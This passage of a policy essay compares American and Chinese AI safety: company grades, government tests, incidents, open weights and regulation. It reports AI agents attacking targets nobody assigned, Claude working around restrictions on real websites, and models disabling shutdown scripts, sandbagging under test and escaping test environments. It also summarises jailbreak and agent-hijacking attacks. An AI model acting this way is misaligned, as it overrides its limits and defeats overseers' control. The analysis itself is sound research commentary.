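- safety frameworks, the written rules for what a company will do if a model becomes dangerous
- existential safety, meaning plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities
- governance and accountability, including protection for whistleblowers
- information sharing

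The evidence comes from public documents and a survey, which five of the nine companies answered in 2026. Seven experts read it and give letter grades from A+ (4.3) to F (0). Each expert grades only the areas they know and decides how much each indicator should count. A company's overall score is the average of its six area grades.

| Company | Country | Score, July 2026 | Grade, December 2025 | Existential safety, July 2026 |
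|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | D | F |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | D | F |
| Alibaba | China | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | US | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | D | F |

The American companies averaged about 1.8 and the Chinese ones about 0.7, a gap of roughly one letter grade. The gap between Anthropic and xAI, both American, was twice as large. The only European company, France's Mistral, came last with 0.33.

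The simple average may understate the American advantage. A company's habits matter most if it might be the first to build advanced AI, and the three highest scorers, which average 2.3, are also the leading American developers. But the advantage then depends on those three keeping their lead. If xAI built advanced AI first, the Index would give no reason to prefer that to Z.ai doing so.

Since December, Meta has risen from sixth place to fourth, xAI has fallen from fourth to seventh, and Z.ai and DeepSeek have both declined. In December, all four had a D, so the clearest division was between three American companies and everybody else. The institute has since added indicators for serious incidents and military use, which may explain some of the changes.

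One of the institute's indicators is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it would be safe. Its views on AI might lead it to give every company low marks, but they give it no obvious reason to favour American ones. One of the seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, heads an AI safety institute in Beijing.

### Safety or disclosure?

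A careful company could still score badly because it publishes little, or little that a foreign reviewer can read. The Future of Life Institute admits that its evidence makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. To reduce this bias, it gives reviewers a guide to China's regulations, which shape what Chinese companies do and disclose.

The area grades give some idea of how much this matters. Converting the letters to numbers and averaging them by country gives:

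| Area | American average | Chinese average |
|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| Safety frameworks | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Risk assessment | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| Governance and accountability | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Existential safety | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Current harms | 1.5 | 1.4 |

The American advantage almost disappears on current harms, the area that depends most on how products behave. Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C- there, ahead of Meta and xAI. One reviewer thought Alibaba's models did better on safety benchmarks than expected.

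This doesn't show that the two countries' models are equally safe. The current-harms grade also covers watermarks, privacy and military contracts, which have little to do with whether a company might cause a catastrophe by accident. Reviewers marked Meta down over children's safety, and xAI because people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of minors. Those failures are serious, but they are weak evidence of how either company would handle a model that could escape its control.

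Language and secrecy don't explain the whole gap either. Z.ai answered the institute's survey and still got an F for risk assessment. Documents also have some value in themselves. A company that never checks whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon won't know when to hold the model back, and outsiders can't correct tests they never see. Missing results also affect the 2026 edition of Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field. The American advantage is therefore largely in testing, rules and openness, which probably reduce risk, though nobody knows by how much.

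### Promises that depend on rivals

All five American companies had published a safety framework by June 2026, and none of the three Chinese companies had. Reviewers judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed. It defines levels of risk, specifies what should trigger stronger protection, makes a named officer responsible and provides for outside review.

Even the better frameworks leave much to the companies' discretion, and few set numerical thresholds. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and the Future of Life Institute could not establish which body at Google DeepMind can halt a release without the executives' agreement. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had been using a model widely for some time before outside experts finished testing it. Those tests would come too late to prevent a misaligned model from causing trouble inside the company.

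Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a competitor behaves differently. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the reviewers, told the Future of Life Institute that companies now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

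These changes may matter more to the safety claim than the scores do. In the racing model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams drop precautions when a rival is close behind, and some of these companies have now written a similar exception into their own rules. Their present care is therefore weak evidence of how they would behave in a close race with China. Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, made a comparable pledge when it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, promising not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below set thresholds. But by June 2026 it had not published a framework defining those thresholds. The weakened American pledges therefore narrow the difference between the two sides but do not put the Chinese companies ahead.

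Z.ai staff have since helped to write guidance on open-weight models, which they published in November with the Beijing organisation Concordia AI. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers sort models into green, yellow and red zones, and suspend the release of any model in the red zone. This is advice to the whole field, not a promise by Z.ai. But the company had already shown some of the same caution in August with its GLM-5.3 model. It let selected security firms examine the model first, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

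### What American testers found

Tests of the models themselves depend less on what a company chooses to publish. The American government's main tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Two of the tests concerned security:

- **Jailbreaking** means wording a request so that a model ignores its safety training. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models.
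- **Agent hijacking** means hiding instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email, so that it works for an attacker. Agents running on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as the leading American ones to obey. In a simulated office, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.

The differences are large, but the tester had an interest in the result. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. President Trump's AI Action Plan had told the agency to evaluate Chinese models, and one of the agency's jobs is to help keep America in the lead.

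The agency's later work supports that message less, which makes the work more credible. In July 2026, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* described the Chinese model's safeguards as mixed. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. When an automated system searched for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open-weight models, though not as long as the closed American ones. It also refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers used public jailbreaks.

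GLM-5.2 did worse when the danger was less obvious. It never refused on ten tasks that involved building a working attack on software, with no stated criminal purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, although less often than the other Chinese models tested. These tests differ from those of 2025, so they can't show how much Chinese models in general have improved, but at least one Chinese developer can train a model that resists common attacks.

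The comparison also partly reflects how companies deliver their models. For the safeguard tests, CAISI used the American models through the companies' own online services, including any extra filters on the public versions. It downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers, and it warned that Z.ai's online service might give different results. This is a fair test of what an attacker can get, because an attacker can download the weights too, but it is weaker evidence of whether Z.ai's engineers are careless.

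Other American tests of Chinese models offer little evidence about safety. When CAISI examined Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, it reported on capability and censorship but not on safeguards. Its study of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered only capability and cost, and CAISI (2026) estimated that the model was about eight months behind the leading American ones.

CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran a more relevant test on Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K3. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. In one exercise, it attacked a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break into. Kimi K3 got through 17 of the 32 steps on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models averaged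 28.5 steps.

UK AISI and CAISI had switched off the American models' outer layer of safeguards to measure the models' full ability, so the exercise can't show whose safeguards are better. It does show that if their safeguards failed, the American models would be more dangerous than the Chinese ones.

### What Chinese testers found

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute, tests Chinese and Western models side by side. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) examined 18 models, eight of them Chinese, nine American and one French. It found that none crossed the lab's "red lines", the points at which the lab thinks a developer should suspend work.

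One of its tests measured honesty under pressure. The researchers first asked a model a neutral question to find out what it took to be true, and then pressed it to say something false. A model's honesty score is the share of cases in which it stuck to its first answer. The American models averaged 64% and the Chinese ones 53%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest, at 94%, and DeepSeek-V3 lowest, at 45%. But Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o both scored lower than five of the eight Chinese models. As in the Safety Index, the differences between American companies are larger than the difference between the countries.

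Another test gave the opposite result, with the Chinese models scoring as safer. It measured sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test, for example to hide a dangerous ability. Shanghai AI Lab told each model to get a certain percentage of exam questions right and counted it as safer if it missed the target. When the target was below their normal score, the Chinese models missed by 36 percentage points on average and the American ones by 29. This is weak evidence of safety, because hitting the target requires skill and obedience and doesn't show that a model would hide its abilities for reasons of its own.

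*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, tested newer models. In one experiment, AI agents could use code from public repositories that contained something malicious. The researchers counted how often the agents failed to avoid the danger, first without and then with a reminder to treat outside code as potentially unsafe.

| Model | Developer | Unsafe without reminder | Unsafe with reminder |
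|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 95% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 86% | 3% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 84% | 21% |
| GLM-4.7 | Z.ai | 93% | 60% |
| Qwen3-max | Alibaba | 94% | 65% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | MiniMax | 82% | 66% |
| Grok-4 | xAI | 94% | 70% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | ByteDance | 88% | 83% |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 88% | 87% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | ByteDance | 89% | 89% |

Every model was unsafe most of the time without the reminder, regardless of the country it came from. The reminder made the models from the three leading American companies much safer, but most of the others improved far less. Grok-4's results were again similar to those of the Chinese models.

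Training may have made the three more responsive to warnings, or they may just be better at recognising bad code. Their advantage was also less consistent in a related test where agents could reuse unsafe tools they had made themselves. Claude made the unsafe choice 40% of the time with or without the reminder, more often than GLM-4.7 or Qwen3-max did with it.

Shanghai AI Laboratory has no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic or Google, so its results in their favour deserve some weight. Together with the American tests, these results make it likely that the best American models are harder to turn against their users than Chinese ones.

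China's other large testing programme offers no such comparison because its July 2025 assessment included no American models. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, assessed 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. It rated two high-risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable", according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), an issue of the scholar Jeff Ding's newsletter ChinAI.

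CAICT works with an industry alliance to persuade companies to take part in its tests, and issues certificates to those that do. That gives it a reason not to embarrass them, and ChinAI notes that it anonymises most of its results. It still reports bad results, including that one unnamed Chinese model's rate of harmful output tripled when testers tried to provoke it. Chinese institutions are evidently looking for these problems, but the public often can't find out which company has them.

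### More incidents, or more reports?

The best-known recent accidents happened at American companies. In one, the 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a swarm of agents attacked targets nobody had given them. In October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to American government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

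Chinese companies have had such problems too. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute noted that an Alibaba agent had acted without permission, and they credited the company with handling the incident properly.

A simple count of incidents would misleadingly make American companies look worse. Their models are more capable, so an agent that misbehaves can do more. They may also run more agents and look harder for bad behaviour, whereas a company that doesn't monitor its agents will have few incidents to report. Disclosure also differs, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have at least a B- for information sharing, while no Chinese company has better than a D. Some American states now impose reporting duties as well.

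A proper comparison of the two countries would require knowing how many agents each company runs, what those agents are allowed to do, and how much of their activity anyone checks. Nobody has published this information for both countries. The incidents are still useful evidence about the American companies. Even Anthropic, which had the highest overall grade, could not reliably keep its agents within the limits it had set. If American companies are more careful than their Chinese rivals, that does not mean the danger is small.

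### What open weights do to safeguards

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can screen requests, ban users and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. It gives up these controls when it publishes the weights. Tse and colleagues point out that safety training is then the only protection left, and that a small number of harmful training examples can undo it. One competent team can do this and post the altered model online for people with no technical skill to use.

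Safeguards can also fail by accident. Liu and colleagues trained four open-weight models, one of them American, on ordinary instructions mixed with some bad medical advice. Even when the bad advice was only 1% of the material, all four became substantially more dishonest on unrelated questions. A developer that finds such a flaw in its own online service can correct it for everyone, but a corrected open model only helps the users who install it.

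This danger is limited by the expensive hardware that the largest models need, so Tse and colleagues expect serious misuse of them to come mainly from well-resourced groups. Publishing weights also lets independent researchers look for faults and lets defenders run the model on their own machines. Z.ai, which employs some of the framework's contributors, has a commercial interest in open weights, but the framework discusses their risks frankly and advises developers to treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one.

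Leaving dangerous material out of a model's training data may be the most durable safeguard. Studies that Tse and colleagues cite found that models trained on filtered data resisted tampering much better than models given protections after training. Filtering is not complete protection, because a user can still supply the missing information.

Moonshot tried filtering in October with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that the company had removed cyberattack material from the model's training. Its score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, so a Chinese company did sacrifice capability for safety. But the previous model had scored 33%, so the new one was still much better at hacking, and Moonshot published its weights in November.

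Open weights are a reason to think Chinese models are easier to misuse today, but releasing them is a business choice rather than a national trait. OpenAI, Google and Meta have published open-weight models, while Alibaba's Qwen3-max and ByteDance's Doubao are closed. A Chinese company that built something of great military or commercial value might well keep it secret, which would remove this part of the American advantage.

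### Misuse is not loss of control

Most of the tests above measure whether a model will help a person do harm. A misaligned model could refuse every malicious request and still pursue goals of its own, and a model that is easy to jailbreak might never try to escape anyone's control. So the gap between 94% and 8% in the jailbreak test can't be used as an estimate of *g* for loss of control.

More direct evidence about loss of control is thin. In 2025, Shanghai AI Lab tested whether agents would copy themselves to other machines without being told to. It placed most models in its green zone for self-copying and deception, and some reasoning models in the yellow zone, which calls for stronger precautions. No model crossed its warning line for uncontrolled AI research. Those models are now well behind the best, so the results provide little reassurance about current models from either country.

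It is also unclear whether China's preference for open weights makes loss of control more likely. Tse and colleagues left loss of control off their list of added risks because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. This doesn't prove that open weights are safe, but nobody has yet produced the evidence needed to support the claim that Chinese open models are more likely to escape human control.

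The Safety Index is again the main source on companies' preparations. Its reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" even at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but graded these three slightly higher for existential safety because of their research and their support for outside researchers. They found little engagement with the problem at the Chinese companies or at xAI. Several reviewers also described Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the better-graded companies, as racing towards AI that improves itself, at the risk of permanently losing control.

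This complicates any estimate of *g*, which compares the two sides at the time each would build advanced AI, not today. A Chinese company that built it first would have much more capable models than it has now, and might have become more careful as they improved. GLM-5.3's staged release and Moonshot's filtering both came as Chinese models got better at hacking. Both are encouraging, but they address misuse and are little evidence of whether either company could control a misaligned system.

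It is still reasonable to think that American developers have some advantage here. The three American leaders have a much longer record of research on detecting deception in models and monitoring agents that work by themselves, which should help a company keep control of its AI. But no one has shown that their methods would work on a system far more capable than today's. The American companies also publish much of this research, so Chinese developers can use it too.

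## Which government asks more of its developers on safety?

China's government asks more of developers before they release a product to the public, and it has clearer power to stop a product. But it mostly checks whether the product's output is politically and legally acceptable. In the United States, California imposes the strongest duties on catastrophic risk, while the federal government has mostly relied on voluntary promises. None of these governments requires an independent auditor to check whether a developer can keep control of its most capable models.

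### What a Chinese developer must do

China's AI rules grew out of its internet rules. In 2022, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, began requiring services that could influence public opinion to file details of their recommendation algorithms within ten working days of launch. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* infers from this deadline that officials first had in mind a simple registration after launch. The Interim Measures of July 2023 extended the system to generative AI. Developers now cannot legally launch a model in China until they have filed with the CAC and met its standards, according to Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and censorship.

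To meet those standards, a developer must test its model with questions it writes itself. It needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions, covering 31 listed risks and every language and type of content the service offers, and must update the bank at least once a month. Under the 2024 version of the standard, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, the developer draws at least 1,000 questions at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The standards also include rules for filtering and labelling training data.

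Colville found that violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, top the list of risks. The list also includes risks that would appear in any country's rules, such as algorithmic bias, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement. A body that helped draft the standard also helped write a set of sample questions, some of which test whether a model answers that advocating human rights can threaten state power. A model could answer these questions correctly and still be able to hack its way out of a test environment, because they test what it tells users rather than what it can do.

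Several other binding rules apply after launch or to particular products:

- Since September 2025, services have had to put visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden ones in the file's metadata.
- Since July 2026, companies may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives, and providers of AI companions must step in when a user is at risk of suicide.
- In September 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles of guidance on civil liability for deepfakes, voice cloning and AI hallucinations, as Mills (2026) reported in *AI Regulation China Sets 24 Civil Liability Rules*.

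These rules deal with harms that already happen, and none is mainly about catastrophe. An April 2026 regulation on ethics review comes closer to addressing it. According to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), the regulation requires companies, universities and research institutes to set up committees that review AI projects before they begin, with an extra round of expert review for some high-risk projects. An earlier draft called for committees only "where conditions permit".

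Ethics review matters because the 2023 measures apply only to services for the public. A company that uses a powerful model only internally doesn't have to file it, although a misaligned model could still do great damage. An ethics committee could in principle catch the danger earlier. But the company usually appoints its own committee, and Concordia AI expects the rule's effect to depend on details that officials have yet to write.

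China has a fast system for reporting incidents, but it was not designed for misaligned AI. Under general cybersecurity rules in force since November 2025, most network operators must report serious incidents within four hours. These rules would cover an AI agent that broke into a company's servers, but probably not a model that deceived its developers without damaging anything. China also has guidelines for grading and responding to AI incidents, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found that they barely address frontier risks. It also found that the new AI clause in China's Cybersecurity Law creates no new duties for companies.

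In the national emergency plan of February 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, included AI safety risks among the dangers that officials should monitor and prepare for, along with earthquakes and epidemics. Foreign writers often cite the plan as evidence that Beijing takes AI risk seriously. It could matter a great deal in a crisis, but it assigns tasks to officials and doesn't require developers to test, report or withhold anything.

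### What China says about loss of control

China addresses loss of control mostly in non-binding documents. The most important is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the standards committee TC260 writes under the CAC's guidance. The first version, in September 2024, said future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The second, a year later, added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

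The third version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026), treats some of these dangers as present. TC260 writes that models may take system permissions without authorisation, deceive their evaluators and hide what they can do. It cites reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts and of others that deliberately did badly once they realised they were being tested. It also describes models that broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to raise their scores, which closely matches the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. TC260 warns that AI is starting to improve itself, and that the speed and direction of that improvement might escape human control.

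This is at least as frank as what American officials have published on the subject. But TC260 also calls AI innovation and development the "first priority", and its list of risks includes foreign export controls that cut off chip supplies.

In *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a Chinese-language interview, the law scholar Wen Yuheng said that the Framework is not mandatory but gives regulators a yardstick for judging companies. When the second version appeared, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, thought it might preview technical standards and possibly regulations.

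In May 2026, the CAC and other agencies went further in guidelines for AI agents, telling developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from bad behaviour by agents, and to leave final decisions with users. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" among the risks, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Chinese standards let developers hire an outside body to assess their models but don't require it.

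It is unclear how worried China's leaders are about losing control of AI. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping said that AI should always remain under human control. A contributor to the Stanford DigiChina forum *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* called this Xi's first known mention of loss of control in connection with AI specifically. The contributor added that "control" can mean several things in Chinese policy, including political control and a preference for domestic technology, and doubted that the leaders were worried about misaligned AI in the way researchers are. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon.

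### How evenly Beijing enforces its rules

Enforcement is most visible for content rules. The CAC stepped up enforcement in 2026 and penalised apps including Jianying and Jimeng AI for breaking the labelling rules, as Mills (2026) reported in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*. Both apps belong to ByteDance, one of China's largest technology companies, so the penalties were not limited to small firms.

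Even the political rules have uneven results. Colville asked three Chinese models to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Z.ai's and DeepSeek's models gave stock replies praising the government's work and named no programmes. Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended some but added official language about national unity. All three companies had signed a safety pledge or helped to draft the standard. One question to three models is a tiny sample, and Colville asked at least one of them in English through an outside provider, but the answers suggest that companies have some freedom in how they comply.

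Enforcement on catastrophic risk is much less evident. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a collection of observations from the Shanghai conference, reports that Chinese regulators concentrate on content, not on catastrophic misuse or loss of control, and that Chinese laboratories treat safety as a matter of compliance. If so, laboratories will do what regulators check and have little official reason to do more.

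Concordia AI's regular survey of the field is a better guide to research than to enforcement. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier safety and identified 11 research groups behind a large share of them. Such research can grow whether or not regulators enforce anything, though it gives them better tests if they decide to. Beijing does enforce its labelling and political rules, but without figures on how many filings the CAC rejects, and why, one can't say how consistently. Beijing's concern about loss of control has not yet led to penalties comparable to those for missing labels.

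### California's law

The main American rules on catastrophic risk are in SB 53, a law that took effect on 1 January 2026 in California, where most of the leading American developers are based. Its strictest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold meant to cover the largest models.

Such a company must publish a safety framework and follow it. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks and of how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, which China's filing system does not cover. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

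SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of several ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. A binding American law therefore covers loss of control, which China addresses mainly in guidance.

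The duties are weaker than this definition might suggest. The law doesn't prescribe any test or set a level of danger at which a company must stop. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Loss of control by itself counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate provision covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. The agents in the Hugging Face incident hurt nobody, so a developer's duty to report something similar could depend on how lawyers read that provision.

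The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). For a company like that, the embarrassment would matter more than the fine. The first public dispute over compliance came in February 2026, when a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law in releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

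The Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states that had them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and SB 53 was still in force in November 2026. The most detailed American rules on catastrophic risk exist despite federal efforts to override state laws, so they are weak evidence that Washington would do more than Beijing to prevent an accident.

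### The White House Accord

Washington's main response to the AI incidents of 2026 was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September. "Super intelligence" here is simply Trump's new official name for AI. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) described the four layers of control that the companies agreed to establish:

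1. Internal controls to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that models don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team to check that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board to oversee the other three and receive their reports.

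On paper, this goes further than SB 53 or the Chinese rules because it includes an outside audit of how a company controls its models from training onwards. If all six companies carried it out properly, it would fix several weaknesses reviewers have found in their safety frameworks.

But the accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories said it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Basu reported that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. A company that ignored the accord would risk bad publicity and perhaps the president's anger. Several of the signatories had already weakened earlier voluntary promises to pause, so their signatures alone aren't much reassurance.

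Two interventions suggest that the US government can still restrict AI models it considers dangerous, though its power to do so is improvised. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to block foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, days after their release. RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the department acted after Amazon said researchers had got round Mythos 5's guardrails. OpenAI then limited access to its GPT-5.6 model, citing a government request, according to Expert Insights' *New Chinese Open-Weight AI Model On Par With Mythos*. Export controls keep technology from foreigners, so they would do nothing about a misaligned model running inside an American company.

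### The two systems compared

The table compares what each government can require with what it only recommends. It uses California's law where there is no US federal law.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Required for public services, mostly on content. Ethics committees must review projects beforehand. | No set test. California requires large developers to publish their risk assessments. |
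| Outside audit | Officials review filings. Developers may hire outside assessors. | California requires disclosure of any outside evaluation. The accord includes an auditor, but is voluntary. |
| Incident reporting | Serious cyber incidents, usually within four hours. AI guidelines barely cover frontier risks. | Critical safety incidents in California within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. |
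| Power to block a model | Strong for public services. The CAC can refuse a filing or suspend a service. | No licence needed. California can seek fines, and Washington has used export controls. |
| Loss of control | In the Framework and the agent guidelines, but not central to the filing tests. | In California's binding definitions, and partly in the voluntary accord. |

China is stronger on testing before release and has more power to block a model, while California covers loss of control better. Which matters more depends on the kind of accident. If a regulator learned a week before launch that a chatbot could help people make a nerve agent, China's system would work better because officials could refuse the launch. But if the danger came from a model that a company was still using internally, the government would be more likely to learn about it under California's SB 53, though the information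 might arrive months later and the state could not order the company to stop.

### The case for China's system

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Matt Sheehan (2026), who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, calls China's AI regulations the most extensive and detailed in the world and says that they did not dramatically slow innovation. Chinese regulators started with information control, but they built a system of registration, testing and technical standards that they have since used for labelling, companion chatbots and AI agents. They could add tests for dangerous capabilities to this system without creating a new regulator.

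In *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI*, Madeline Carr (2026) similarly argues that Americans are wrong to treat China as the last difficult participant in a system they have not yet built. Officials in Beijing also seem prepared to delay companies. In *Trivium China Weekly Recap*, a China policy consultancy's newsletter, Schaefer lists a "willingness to slow model releases" among the features of Beijing's approach.

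A system built for one purpose may not work well for another, which weakens this case. Checking answers against a list of forbidden topics requires censors and a question bank, but finding out whether a model is hiding its abilities requires researchers who can study it for weeks. Sheehan notes that technical research on frontier safety is newer in China than in the United States. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether the Chinese system is working. Sheehan doesn't recommend copying it, since much of it conflicts with American principles of free speech and limits on state power over companies.

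Industry also influences the Chinese rules. Ten of the 17 companies that signed the December 2024 safety pledge contributed to the standard that their own models must meet. The first draft of the rules on AI companions required a human to take over when a user was at risk of suicide, but the final version, according to Concordia AI, requires only "necessary intervention measures". The state can overrule its companies but doesn't always choose to. That doesn't show that the regulators are weak, and companies often know best which rules are workable.

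### The case for America's system

The best case for the United States rests on safeguards outside its AI rules. A journalist can investigate a company, an employee can leak a document, and a court can hold either the company or the government accountable. On the day the companies signed the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The information came out without a regulator having to ask for it. A Chinese newspaper would find it much harder to publish a similar investigation of a company the government regards as a national champion.

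American securities law punishes companies for misleading investors, which is one reason a company might warn them, as Anthropic did in its prospectus, that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Independent researchers in the United States can also publish bad results about named companies. Chinese researchers publish frank technical work too. In one study that Concordia AI describes, a team from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile tested ten frontier models and found that eight showed misaligned behaviour more than 65% of the time. But the state institute CAICT anonymises most of its test results, so the public can't pressure the companies that did worst.

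Independent courts limit the government as well as companies. They make it harder for officials to use safety as an excuse to punish a company they dislike, but they could also delay an order to stop a dangerous model. A Chinese company is far less likely to win a lawsuit against the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC).

All of these American safeguards are better at exposing failures than at preventing them. The New York Times, for example, published its story after the hacking had happened. Exposure is enough for many technologies, because companies learn from scandals and lawsuits and make the next product safer, but it would not be enough for an accident that nobody could undo. The press and the courts may still reduce that risk by making companies more careful in advance, but nobody has measured by how much. They are a reason to think the American system is better than its written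 rules, but a much weaker reason to think it would stop the first serious loss of control.

### What may change

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections and will take control in January 2027. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale (2026) expected AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Congress doesn't need the president's agreement to force executives to testify and hand over documents, so more disclosure is the most likely early result. New duties for developers will be harder to pass into law. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, the news site Transformer (2026) thought that strong AI legislation had become much more likely but would still need Trump's signature. The new majority should at least find it easier to stop a bill that overrides SB 53 without a comparable replacement.

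Chinese officials announced in November that they were preparing safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, partly out of concern that advanced AI might escape human control, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026). Reports of the announcement gave no timetable. Chinese legal scholars have drafted three versions of a general AI law, but state media have published arguments that conditions are "not ripe" for one. Framework 3.0 suggests tests for deception and unauthorised access. If regulators made passing them a condition of filing, Chinese developers would have to pass a test for loss of control before a public launch, which SB 53 does not require of American developers.

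## How much does it matter whose values govern advanced AI?

Testing rules and incident reports help prevent accidents, while the values claim is about AI that does what its owners want. The United States and China differ more clearly on this second issue. American voters took both houses of Congress away from the governing party in November 2026, and Chinese voters cannot do the same. That is a good reason to prefer an American lead, other things being equal. How much extra danger this preference could justify depends on whether the winner can control its AI, what an American government would do with it, and whether a Chinese lead would give Beijing power over people it does not already rule.

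### The case against a Chinese lead

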